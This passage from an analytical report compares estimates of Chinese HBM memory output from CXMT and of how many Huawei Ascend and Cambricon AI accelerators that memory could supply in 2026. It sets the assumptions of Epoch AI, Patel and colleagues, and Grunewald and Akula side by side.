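| Chinese stacks in 2026 | 2 million | 7 million | 1.55 million |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Packaging yield | No deduction | 70% | 80% |
| Buyers covered | Huawei, with all the memory | All Chinese designers | Huawei, with 77% of the memory |
| Accelerators | 250,000–300,000 | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| Huawei accelerators on Epoch AI's assumptions | 310,000 | 1.08 million | 240,000 |

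Patel and colleagues' chip count is close to Epoch AI's partly because differences in their assumptions cancel out. Patel and colleagues assume twice as many stacks per chip, which lowers their count, but they deduct nothing for failed packages or other buyers, which raises it. The two estimates of memory supply are also similar in gigabytes. Patel and colleagues' 2 million stacks would hold 32 million GB at 16 GB each, and Epoch AI's 24 GB stacks would hold 37 million GB.

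Grunewald and Akula's supply figure is four and a half times Epoch AI's, a much wider gap than the one between the accelerator counts. Epoch AI's timing adjustments could account for nearly all of it. Without them, its inputs would give about 6.2 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula don't show how they reached 7 million, but applying CXMT's planned year-end capacity to the whole year would give a similar figure.

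Later evidence counts heavily against the figure of 7 million stacks. At the yield implied by Epoch AI's estimate, CXMT would have needed to start about 37,000 HBM wafers a month throughout the production period. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to reach that rate even by the end of 2026. Reading "dies" literally gives 875,000 stacks, which may be closer to the actual number.

The forecast of 2 million also looks too high for HBM3-class memory, though CXMT may have made some older HBM2 that the recent reports don't cover. Patel and colleagues were right that CXMT could probably make HBM3E in 2026, but only just. They underestimated CXMT's total capacity in 2026, forecasting 257,000 wafers a month, about a fifth below Counterpoint's figure. More DRAM capacity did not bring HBM any sooner, because CXMT's difficulty was making working stacks.

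Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figures put production from non-HBM memory and Chinese HBM at 990,000, just under that limit, but Patel and colleagues had expected about 300,000. They had considered LPDDR and dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models, but Huawei later designed a chip that uses a very similar memory.

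### Cambricon and the other buyers

Huawei has to share China's HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and several smaller designers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. The other 25% in 2026 is about 8.5 million GB, enough for 71,000 accelerators at 96 GB per chip and an 80% packaging yield. The fifth of the stockpile that went to other companies was much larger, at 42 million GB, enough for nearly 350,000 accelerators on the same assumptions. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much remains.

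Cambricon could get more logic chips. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's own factories to take over some of the work that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, does for Huawei, which would leave SMIC with more capacity for Cambricon. This wouldn't give China more memory, so each extra Cambricon chip with HBM would leave less HBM for other companies. The total number of accelerators could still change if the chips carry different amounts of memory. For example, 10 million GB is enough for 83,000 accelerators with 96 GB each, or 125,000 with 64 GB.

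Huawei's assumed share affects the stockpile calculation most. Epoch AI gives Huawei 80% of smuggled memory because that is roughly its share of the computing capacity that Chinese designers produce, and it uses the same percentage for the stockpile. But Huawei's share of computing capacity equals its share of memory only if every company's chips do the same amount of computing per gigabyte. If the other designers' chips did half as much as Huawei's, Huawei would have needed only two-thirds of the memory to produce 80% of the computing capacity. Its remaining stockpile at the start of 2026 would then have been enough for about 107,000 910Cs instead of 280,000.
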